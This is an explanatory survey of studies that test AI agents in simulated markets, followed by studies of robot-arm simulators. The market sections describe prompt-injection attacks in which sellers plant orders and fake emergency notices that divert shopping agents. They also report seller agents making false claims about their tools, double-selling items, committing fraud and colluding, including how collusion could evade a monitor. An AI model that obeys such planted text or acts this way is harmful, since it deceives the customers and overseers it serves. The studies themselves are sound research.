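Agents in a market choose whom to deal with, and one agent's decision can change the offers that others receive, whereas an agent in τ-bench serves one customer at a time and has no rivals. Microsoft Research released Magentic Marketplace in October 2025 to study such markets in simulation. In its larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 sell on behalf of businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in some experiments and building contractors in others.

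### From search to payment

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a purchase has four stages. The customer agent searches a catalogue, which returns names and short descriptions. It then asks some of the businesses about prices and amenities such as parking. A business agent answers from its own menu and can send an offer that lists items, quantities and prices. Finally, the customer agent pays for one of the offers.

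Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worthless. The customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the order's value to the customer. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all purchases.

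One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the plate costs $10.99 on average, V is $21.98. Suppose three restaurants serve it. Restaurant A charges $9.50 but has no outdoor seating, while B charges $10.20 and C charges $12.00, and both have everything she wants. Her utility is −$9.50 at A, $11.78 at B and $9.98 at C. Choosing C instead of B lowers her utility by $1.80, while choosing A lowers it by more than $21 and leaves her worse off than if her agent had bought nothing.

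Bansal and colleagues compare the agents with four simple rules, which consider only businesses that sell the right items.

| Rule | Alice's average utility |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | $4.09 |
| Choose the cheapest, ignoring amenities | −$9.50 |
| Choose at random among those with the right amenities | $10.88 |
| Choose the cheapest with the right amenities (the optimum) | $11.78 |

An agent that beats the first two rules has probably learned something useful from its conversations, because the search results alone don't reliably show the amenities.

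### Good search, poor search and too many results

With "perfect search", each customer agent starts with the three businesses that best match its request. With "lexical search", it must write its own query and page through the results, ten at a time. Under lexical search, the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than both random choice and the cheapest-price rule. Under perfect search, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came close to the optimum. The agents' task after the search is the same in both conditions, so the difference in welfare measures the loss from poor search.

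Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The figures below are approximate totals for the restaurant market from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the work. The optimum is about $2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
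| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 to $1,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |

Microsoft gives $1,400 for GPT-5 in its text but about $1,100 in its chart. The lower figure fits the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual setting.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash had 100 results, it sent more than 100 messages per customer, but its welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's context window and also bring in poor offers early, which the agent then accepts. A tester could separate these two causes by holding back every offer until the last one has arrived. If welfare recovered, the cause would be that agents accept offers too early.

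### Taking the first offer

Customer agents rarely waited to compare offers. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o and the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B took the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in 93% of purchases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b in 80%. An agent choosing at random among three offers would take the first 33% of the time. The lowest rate Bansal and colleagues mention is 60%, for GPT-4.1 with contractors.

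The reported 10- to 30-fold advantage for a business that answers first is less certain than the models' preference for the first offer. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor only 4.5 times as often as the third. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If GPT-OSS-20b took the first offer in 12 of 15 purchases, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 52% to 96%. This rules out random choice, but a ratio that divides by only one or two purchases can double by chance.

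Taking the first offer also isn't always a mistake. In a related test of list order, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses. If the offers in the first-offer test were identical too, the agents lost nothing by not waiting. To measure how much agents lose by accepting the first offer, a tester would have to make the best offer arrive last.

The stronger models showed no clear preference for any position in the search results, whereas Qwen3-4B chose the third business in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. But *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites another test in which shopping agents made 77% of their choices from the top half of the products displayed. So a developer can't assume that an agent will ignore list order in a different shop.

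### Sellers who manipulate

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three versions used persuasion: fake awards, invented popularity ("50,000+ satisfied customers"), and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two others used prompt injection. One was an instruction to customer agents to always choose this restaurant, and the other, stronger one was an emergency notice claiming that the authorities had closed or were investigating the restaurant's rivals.

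| Model | Persuasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The emergency version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and popularity attracted payments | Diverted all payments |
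| Qwen3-14B | Unclear | Unclear |

Qwen3-14B paid little to the manipulative sellers, but it seldom paid anyone, because it often stopped before completing a purchase. Its result is therefore not evidence that it resists manipulation, just as the silent program's passes in τ-bench were not evidence of good service. All of these models have successors, so the list of attacks will stay useful longer than the results.

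### Which results need a crowd

A tester can check whether a result depends on having many agents by replacing all of them except the agent under test with scripts. Most of the results above would probably still hold, because one customer agent is enough to test the effect of a fake award or a preference for the first of three offers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier test, ABxLab, in which changing prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts on shopping pages caused large, predictable shifts in what agents chose. The experiment with 100 results needs many businesses, but scripts could play them too.

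Bansal and colleagues mention no limit on stock, so one customer's purchase apparently leaves the others' options unchanged. In that case, the 100 customers are more like 100 separate test cases than a crowd. Bansal and colleagues most fear a race among businesses to answer first at the expense of quality, however, and that does require sellers who respond to their rivals. The simulated sellers had no way to invest in speed, so the researchers predicted this race but did not observe it.

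A script also can't outbid an agent for the last item on sale, as another buyer can when each item is unique. Anthropic ran a market with unique items among its own staff.

### Four runs of one office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

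Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In Runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only Run A was binding, which the employees learned only after they had answered a survey about all four runs. The agents in Run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

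In an ordinary market, people who pay for a stronger agent may also own better goods or set higher minimum prices. If they earn more, it's hard to tell whether the agent is the reason. Using a coin toss to decide who gets the stronger model avoids this problem. The parallel runs also let Anthropic compare sales of the same item under both models. In one mixed run, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in the other, Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

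Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once by an Opus agent and once by a Haiku agent. Opus got $3.64 more on average. Using all four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller gets $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer pays $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12.

Comparing simple averages would have exaggerated the effect of the buyer's model on price. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. The estimated effect for a given item was only $2.45, and the rest of the difference may reflect differences in what the two groups bought.

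Anthropic didn't assign negotiating instructions at random, so its evidence about their effect is weaker. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

Random assignment within one market also doesn't show whether people would trade more if everyone switched to Opus, because the agents compete for the same goods. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Suppose every Opus agent took one deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. With equal numbers of each, Opus users would each gain one deal and Haiku users would each lose one, creating a gap of two without increasing the total number of deals. To learn whether switching everyone to Opus would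 increase trade, Anthropic would have to compare whole markets, and it had only two of each kind.

### Did people notice a weaker agent?

The survey found little sign that they did. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave deals an average of 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

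People may be able to tell the difference despite this result. With 28 people, the 95% interval for the share who would prefer the Opus run extends from about 40% to nearly 80%, so many of them may have noticed. They also had little reason to examine differences of a few dollars in mostly hypothetical deals. Still, an owner shouldn't rely on customer complaints to find out that an agent bargains badly, because customers don't see what price another agent would have got.

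An agent acting for a real owner made a different kind of mistake when it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Magentic Marketplace's formula would score such a purchase as a success if it matched the request and the price was acceptable, because V does not account for what the customer already owns.

Anthropic concedes that it didn't make Project Deal's market especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the agents had little reason to deceive each other. Neither Project Deal nor Magentic Marketplace had ratings or fines for cheating, and neither gave sellers repeated chances to learn how to exploit the buyers' agents. Several studies from 2026 add one or more of these features.

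### Sellers who adapt to the buyers

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two types of market, one for Amazon data and one for Instagram data, in which agents choose among ten data tools. They first ran every tool on every target, so they knew which of 360 questions each tool could answer. A buyer agent saw only a description of up to 300 characters for each tool. Seller agents could rewrite these descriptions before each of 19 rounds, after seeing their rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Their only instruction was to try to be chosen more often.

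Sellers running on each of the five models tested began to claim that their tools returned data they usually didn't. This did buyers little harm with four of the models. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the tools sounded alike. Buyers' success rate on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% that choosing at random would have given. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

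The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had chosen well when the tools' vendors wrote the descriptions. Once the descriptions converged, the buyers chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Testing either buyer with a fixed set of honest descriptions would not have revealed this failure, because it develops as sellers react to the buyers and to one another.

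A developer can detect part of the problem earlier by testing a seller agent. Tang and colleagues gave each seller a real sample of its tool's output and counted the claims that the sample contradicted. Within three rewrites, this count in the markets that later collapsed rose above the highest level in any other market. In a shorter experiment, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return made the exaggeration mild. But the buyers don't control the sellers' instructions, and these buyers had no memory, so they couldn't learn to avoid a tool that had failed them.

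### Ratings, inspections and fines

Buyers can remember bad sellers in the simulated shops of Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. GPT-4o plays both sides, buyers rate sellers after each purchase, and everyone remembers earlier rounds. An honest seller earns $4 on a high-quality item, but one that passes off a low-quality item as high-quality earns $6. In half of the markets, sellers can also attach a warrant to a claim by depositing $8, which they lose if a buyer successfully challenges it. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability c, the cheating seller expects to earn

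6 − 8c dollars,

which is less than the honest $4 once c exceeds one quarter. Sellers can avoid this risk by offering no warrant, but buyers can then avoid those sellers.

Runs with ratings alone averaged 45.8 counterfeit sales, and runs with both ratings and warrants averaged 14.0, though results varied widely between the five runs of each kind. Adding warrants made little difference when Lei and colleagues told sellers they were in a price war, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 under ratings alone.

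In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, ratings and ownership records. After 30 simulated days, they copied the market and ran each copy for another week. This resembles an environment fork, except that the history was also simulated. The model under test took over the same 20 agents in every copy, so no model could do better by inheriting better goods or a better reputation. They tested five models with three sets of instructions in three starting markets, which required 45 copies. Each combination ran only once, so luck could still have affected the results.

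Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to sell the same item to more than one buyer, making 71 such attempts in total. That rose to 107 when the agents had sales targets and deadlines. Each negotiation can look reasonable on its own, so a tester who reads one conversation at a time would miss the conflict. BazaarBench's design also contributes, because it doesn't reserve an item when the seller accepts an offer. Doing so would prevent many of these double sales.

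When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the platform recorded 33% of sellers' deals as complete even though the item was missing or misdescribed, up from 15% without those instructions. The share of all deals recorded as complete fell only from 86% to 83%, so a scorer that counted completed deals would have missed most of the fraud. The exploitative agents also earned more, $33 a week compared with $20. Wang and colleagues then recalculated these earnings on the assumption that buyers who had inspected an item would refuse it if it was missing or worse than described. The exploitative agents' earnings fell to $18.18 and the other agents' to $17.65, so the profit from fraud depended almost entirely on buyers accepting items despite problems that an inspection should have revealed.

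*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written ban could stop collusion, such as the price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, or whether fines were needed. In its simulated market, two firms decide how much of two products to make, and they can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the rival. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce it. When a monitoring program issued warnings, fines and suspensions, the rate fell to 5.6%.

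They give a simple condition for a penalty to deter a firm that cares only about profit:

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the monitor catches the collusion, S is the loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in $30 and the monitor catches one case in five, the penalty must be at least $150. The drop to 5.6% may overstate the benefit, because the monitor and the scorer both look for collusion in the firms' public output and market shares. A firm that learned to collude in a less visible way would escape both.

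A one-sentence instruction restrained Tang and colleagues' Gemini sellers, but a written policy failed to stop these firms from colluding. The models, markets and incentives differed, so an owner can't infer from either result whether an instruction will work elsewhere. The owner has to test it with the intended model and incentives.

### Many copies of one model

A market may contain thousands of agents that run on the same model and make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this in agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

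N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For copies of the same model, ρ was 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. When the agents ran on different models, ρ was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

These numbers don't apply directly to shopping, where customers want different things. But a fake award that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many other copies that read it, so the manipulator could win a large share of the market at once. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products, and that a model update can substantially shift market shares. Tests in which every seller runs on the same model may exaggerate some failures. All ten sellers in Tang and colleagues' worst markets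 ran on Gemini, and a mixture of models might have kept some descriptions distinct. Collusion is also weaker among agents that differ, according to research cited in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026).

Competition for limited supplies can partly correct herding. In a simulated freight market, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that shippers' agents crowded onto the same carriers at first, then spread out as those carriers filled up and raised their prices. Concentration still settled at 2.4 times the level expected from random choice. A test would overstate the herding if it stopped after the first round or if popular sellers never ran out of stock. In financial markets, however, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that similar agents can make one another's errors grow over time, because each responds to conditions that the others have already distorted.

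## Robot arms: checking simulators against real trials

A simulator for a robot arm has to calculate things like how a cup looks under a lamp, how the cup slides across a table, and how quickly the arm responds to a command. Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the tape into the container", and output arm movements.

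Developers train most of these policies on recordings of real robots but would like to test them in simulation. A person has to reset the table after every real trial, while a computer can restart a simulated one from exactly the same position. Simulated results are useful only if they predict real ones, so researchers run the same policies in both settings and compare the scores. The difference is called the sim-to-real gap.

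### Where the gap comes from

A capable policy can fail in a simulator because the images look slightly wrong. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that minor differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects, which a person would hardly notice, can cause such failures. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned their scenes with an iPhone, which records colours differently from the robot's cameras. Until they corrected the colours, a policy for pushing a T-shaped block to a target pushed it differently in simulation than in reality.

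Errors in simulated contact and friction can make a policy look better or worse than it is. If the simulated friction is too low, a cup slips out of a grip that would have held it in reality. Other simulators make gripping too easy. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) criticise "magic grasps", which skip realistic contact. With these, a policy that grips badly can pass in simulation and drop the cup in reality.

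The simulated arm may also respond to a command differently from the real one. This mismatch is worse when the policy controls the speed of each joint, because small speed errors add up to a growing error in position. Jain and colleagues therefore tested policies that command joint positions. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company replayed recorded movements of its real arms in simulation and adjusted two settings of the simulated controller until the paths agreed to within millimetres.

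Delays cause a similar problem. If the arm moves at 30 cm per second and the policy receives an image that is a fifteenth of a second old, the arm is 2 cm from where the image shows it. A simulator that leaves out this delay will overrate a policy that can't cope with it. In X Square Robot's simulator, camera images are one step old by default, so that the computer can draw the images and calculate the physics at the same time.

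Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a cup, but a rope can bend anywhere along its length. Zhang and colleagues represent a rope or a plush toy as many small masses joined by springs, then adjust the springs until the simulated object moves as it does in a video of a person handling it. When they gave every spring the same stiffness, the simulated rope did not go into the clip the robot was supposed to thread it through.

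### Three ways to build the simulator

In the oldest method, a designer builds the scene by hand in a physics program, modeling the table and objects and setting the masses, friction and lighting. According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) was the first work to show that such a simulator could be used to evaluate policies for real robot arms. SIMPLER made the images more realistic by placing the background from a real photograph behind the simulated arm and objects.

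This works only if the camera stays still. Most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a flat photograph can't show the scene from each new angle as the wrist moves. SIMPLER also required a lot of manual work on shapes, lighting and textures.

PolaRiS, released in December 2025, reconstructs the scene from a video instead. The developer films the empty scene for two to five minutes, with a printed pattern of known size on the table to set the scale. A program fills a virtual space with small, flat, coloured discs and adjusts them until they reproduce the frames of the video. This technique, a form of Gaussian splatting, can show the scene from angles the developer didn't film. The program also extracts solid surfaces from the discs so a physics engine can calculate collisions.

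The developer scans the robot separately, and only has to do so once. Each disc in the robot's scan is attached to a particular part of the arm and moves with it. For the movable objects, a generative model turns one or more photographs into three-dimensional shapes, including the sides the photographs don't show. The developer then arranges the scene, estimates the objects' masses and defines what counts as success. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. However, the contact settings are the physics engine's defaults, so the scene's physics may be much less realistic than its appearance.

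The third method uses a video model instead of a physics engine. The model takes the current camera image and the policy's next movement, and generates the camera image that would follow. The policy chooses its next movement based on the generated image, and the cycle repeats. Developers don't have to model physical properties such as the friction of a cup, but the generated video isn't guaranteed to obey the laws of physics.

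### Measuring agreement

SIMPLER used two measures of agreement that later studies adopted. Let Rᵢ be the real score of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated score, with means R̄ and S̄. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, and about 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

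Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious a simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference between its real score and any of theirs. If there are none, the value is 0. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies, so lower is better.

Here are both measures for four invented policies.

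| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap to a wrongly ranked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.10 (to C) |
| C | 50% | 40% | 0.10 (to B) |
| D | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The real mean is 52.5 and the simulated mean is 35. The products of the deviations add up to 1,450, and the squared deviations to 1,875 and 1,300. So r is 1,450 / √(1,875 × 1,300), or 0.93. MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 4, or 0.05.

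Even with these good results, a developer can't rely on the simulator to choose between B and C, because it gives the worse one a higher score. For those two alone, r would be −1. The overall r is high mostly because A and D differ so much. Neither measure checks whether simulated scores are close to real ones, either. If every simulated score were halved, r would still be 0.93 and MMRV 0.05, but A would score 30% in the simulator and 80% in reality.

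MMRV can also make a useless simulator look better than it is. Suppose all four policies fail every simulated run. In the formula that Jain and colleagues use, a tie counts against only the weaker policy in each pair, so MMRV is (0 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.60) / 4, or 0.275. A simulator that reversed the whole ranking would get 0.475. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in a hand-built simulation of the rope task, where nearly every policy failed. Its MMRV was 0.270, better than the 0.343 of another simulator with a much higher r.

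### What PolaRiS found

Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real set-ups, three at the University of Washington and three at Princeton. The tasks included stacking blocks and putting food into a bowl. For each task, they ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in simulation, giving partial credit for completed steps. A program graded the simulated runs, and a person graded the real ones by the same rules.

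The policies first needed some extra training on simulated images. Jain and colleagues recorded about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes, which shared no objects with the six test scenes, and mixed them with real recordings in a ratio of one to nine. Without this training, the simulated scores were too unreliable to rank the policies, but too much of it made the predictions worse. It also means that the policy tested in the simulator is slightly different from the developer's original.

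After this training, r averaged 0.9 over the six set-ups and was 0.81 in the worst one. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a large set of real-world trials shared among many evaluators. Libero, a popular hand-built test, was much less informative. After training on Libero's own demonstrations, nearly every policy succeeded in 90% to 95% of its tasks, although the policies' real performance ranged from poor to good.

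The correlations are less precise than they look because Jain and colleagues compared at most five policies. With five policies and an r of 0.9, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.99. Similar results in six set-ups make a lucky match less likely, but the same policies appear in all six. These policies also differ widely in ability, as A and D do in the invented example. The evidence therefore supports using PolaRiS to separate strong policies from weak ones more than it supports using it to choose between two versions of a good policy.

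A high correlation between real and simulated scores doesn't show that the scorer measures the right thing. In one task, the instruction was to scrub a frying pan with a sponge, but the policy got full marks for moving the sponge into the pan. The two scores can agree perfectly on this task even if no policy ever scrubs anything.

### Images or physics?

Jain and colleagues connected a real arm to the simulator to find out whether images or physics caused more of the gap. In one experiment, the policy received real images while the real arm copied the simulated arm's movements, and performance did not fall. In the other, the policy received simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real arm's movements, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. They concluded that images were the main cause.

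The experiments don't fully separate the two causes. In the first, the arm handled real objects, so the experiment tested the simulated arm's movement but not simulated contact or friction. In the second, success depended on simulated objects, so poor contact physics may have contributed to the fall. Both experiments used only one policy, π0-FAST.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of object physics. They ran several types of policy, saved at different stages of training, in their full simulator and in versions that each lacked one feature. They also compared the full simulator with Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator from Nvidia. The table gives r for each version.

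| Simulator | Plush toy into a box | Rope through a clip | T-shaped block to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab | Not possible | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Removing the fitted physics made almost no difference to the predictions for the rigid block, but removing the colour correction made them much worse. Predictions for the plush toy depended more on the physics. A developer whose robot handles only boxes and blocks should work on the images first, while one whose robot packs soft toys will probably need to measure how the toys bend. Zhang and colleagues reached these correlations without training the policies on any simulated images. They changed the simulator's colours instead, so they could test each policy unchanged.

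### The right order at the wrong level

In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested two policies, ACT and π0, in a simulator that also uses reconstructed scenes. They had trained both only on real recordings.

| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle on a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce on bread | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
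| Stack two cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans on a rack | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 41% | 55% | 43.5% |

The simulator correctly ranks π0 above ACT on average and ACT above π0 at stacking cans. But its average success rates for the two policies are 9 and 11.5 percentage points too low. A developer who requires at least 50% success would reject both policies based on the simulated scores, even though both meet that threshold in the real trials.

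The gap between simulated and real scores is better established than the ranking of the policies. Jiang and colleagues ran ten real trials of each policy on each task, or 40 per policy. With so few trials, the difference between policies' real scores is uncertain by up to about 22 points either way, so the real lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance. But the simulated score is lower than the real one in all eight comparisons. If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, the chance of all eight pointing the same way would be under 1%. A consistent error is less harmful than an erratic one, because a developer can estimate it from a few paired trials and correct for it.

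### Which tasks, and how the robot does them

X Square Robot's 2026 comparison covers eight tasks. Five involve general manipulation, such as putting fruit into a basket. The other three require precision: putting a pair of glasses on a shelf with two arms, sliding a ring along a rod, and stacking three cups into a tower. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.96 for the five general tasks but only 0.74 for all eight. The corresponding correlations for partial progress were 0.99 and 0.84.

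A developer could quote any of these four numbers from the same runs. In its summary, the company gives 0.84 without mentioning that this is the figure for partial progress. The 0.96 figure is the wrong one to rely on for a robot that will stack cups, because it excludes tasks of that kind. A developer who sorts tasks into "general" and "precise" only after seeing the results can also make the "general" group look as good as they like.

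These correlations also differ from those in PolaRiS because X Square Robot compared one policy's scores on different tasks. They show whether the simulator can predict which tasks are hard for that policy, but not whether it can predict which of two policies is better.

In one task, the robot had to put a spoon into a bowl. It succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, but the simulated robot made repeated attempts in nearly every run, and needed about ten in the run that X Square Robot describes. With a time limit that allowed only three attempts, the simulated success rate could have been close to zero.

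In the glasses task, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones. After a failed attempt, the legs of the glasses could fold up, leaving the glasses in a position the policy couldn't handle. A small simulator error that only slows the robot down in the spoon task, where it can try again, therefore causes complete failure in the glasses task.

Kim and colleagues also found many repeated attempts in their simulator. In successful runs, π0 closed and reopened its gripper an average of 4.6 times before reaching the goal, compared with 2.7 times for the newer π0.5. Sometimes a policy reached the goal and then undid its work before time ran out. Such a run counts as a success if the scorer stops it when the goal is first reached, but not if the scorer checks the scene at the end. A tester comparing a simulator with reality should therefore record the number of attempts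 and the time taken as well as the outcome.

### Video models and unsafe actions

Jain and colleagues also tested their policies in Ctrl-World, an open video model for robots, and had people judge the generated videos. The videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched an object, which made them hard to score. Some policies were ranked in the wrong order, with an MMRV of 0.22.

Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on Veo, its video model. Jain and colleagues describe those results, and the ones Ctrl-World's developers reported, as promising but limited to a narrower range of scenes than their own tests. The poor result Jain and colleagues got with Ctrl-World therefore doesn't show that every video model would fail. A developer would still need to check a new model on the intended scenes before trusting it.

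A video model that ranks policies correctly may still not predict unsafe actions. Suppose a policy knocks a glass off the table in 2% of runs. A model that never shows the glass falling could still predict the success rate almost perfectly. It might be more likely to miss such accidents if its training videos mostly show robots doing their tasks well. PolaRiS has the same limitation because its scoring rules give full marks for putting the tape into the container, whatever else the arm hits on the way.

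A direct test would use recordings of real trials in which the robot hit something or spilled a drink, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The video model would receive the first image and the robot's movements, and judges would check whether the generated video shows the accident. If it did so for 18 of 20 accidents, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%. The test would also need recordings of uneventful trials, because a model that showed an accident in every video would detect all the real ones.

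### From the laboratory to the home

The six scenes in PolaRiS are copies of laboratory set-ups, so their correlations are weak evidence of how a policy will do in a home kitchen, where drawers may stick or the lamp may stand behind the robot. PolaRiS can partly address this problem, because a developer can film the actual kitchen and have a simulated copy within an hour. But this doesn't help with the thousands of homes the developer has never visited.

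X Square Robot's results suggest that changing the scene greatly affects how well a policy performs. The company tested one of its own policies in simulated scenes like those in its training data and again in scenes with different backgrounds, lighting and objects. For some tasks it also changed the gripper, the cameras and the height of the table. The policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% overall, and from 90% to zero on a task that involved putting a cup on a plate.

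Kim and colleagues built MolmoSpaces, a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes. People designed some by hand, but programs generated most, including houses with up to ten rooms. For picking up objects, the correlation (r) between simulated scores and the results of 752 real RoboArena trials was 0.96. The real and simulated scenes were not copies of each other, so this agreement can't come from matching one particular table. For opening and closing drawers and doors, the correlation was also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

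Such a large collection also lets researchers change one condition at a time. Covering the wrist camera reduced π0.5's success rate to 2%, and covering the other camera reduced it to 20%, while changes in lighting had little effect. The gap between π0 and π0.5 depended on how the instruction was worded. π0 was within about one percentage point of π0.5 with common phrases from the training data, but 14 points behind with other phrases. The better policy for a home also depends partly on the objects in it. π0.5 did better on mugs and bowls, which it could grasp from above, while a rival policy called CAP did better on bottles and apples, which it could grasp from the side.

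The scenes are varied, but the programs that generated them set how often a cluttered table or a narrow shelf appears, and those frequencies may not match real homes. The strong correlation applies only to picking up an object, which counts as a success once the object has risen by one centimetre. None of the eight MolmoSpaces tasks involves handing something to a person. Kim and colleagues validated the ranking of policies, but this doesn't prove that a covered camera or an unusual phrase would have the same effect on a real robot as in simulation.

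To find out how a policy performs in homes, a developer has to try it in some. For a fixed number of trials, spreading them over many homes gives a more precise average than running most of them in a few.

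## Combining a few real robot trials with many simulated ones

SureSim, a statistical method that Badithela and colleagues released in October 2025, estimates one policy's real performance. The developer runs a few situations both on the real robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. SureSim uses the paired trials to correct for the simulator's error.

SureSim is a form of prediction-powered inference, a technique from 2023 that combines a few reliable measurements with many less reliable predictions. In one early application, people sorted a limited number of galaxy images into spiral and non-spiral, and a computer vision model sorted far more. Researchers used the human labels to correct the model's average error. In SureSim, real trials replace the human labels, and the simulator replaces the vision model.

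### Correcting the simulated score

Let Yᵢ be the real score in paired situation i, and fᵢ the simulated score in the same situation. There are n paired situations and N extra ones, whose simulated scores are f′ⱼ. The two-stage estimate of the policy's real average is

(1/N) Σ f′ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first term is the average simulated score on the extra runs. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated scores on the paired runs.

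Suppose a policy succeeds in 65% of 40 real trials, 75% of the simulated copies of those trials, and 78% of 1,000 further simulations. The rectifier is 65 − 75 = −10 points, so the estimate is 78 − 10 = 68%. This is higher than the 65% from the real trials alone because the policy did 3 points better in the further simulations than in the simulated copies, which suggests that the 40 paired situations were slightly harder than usual.

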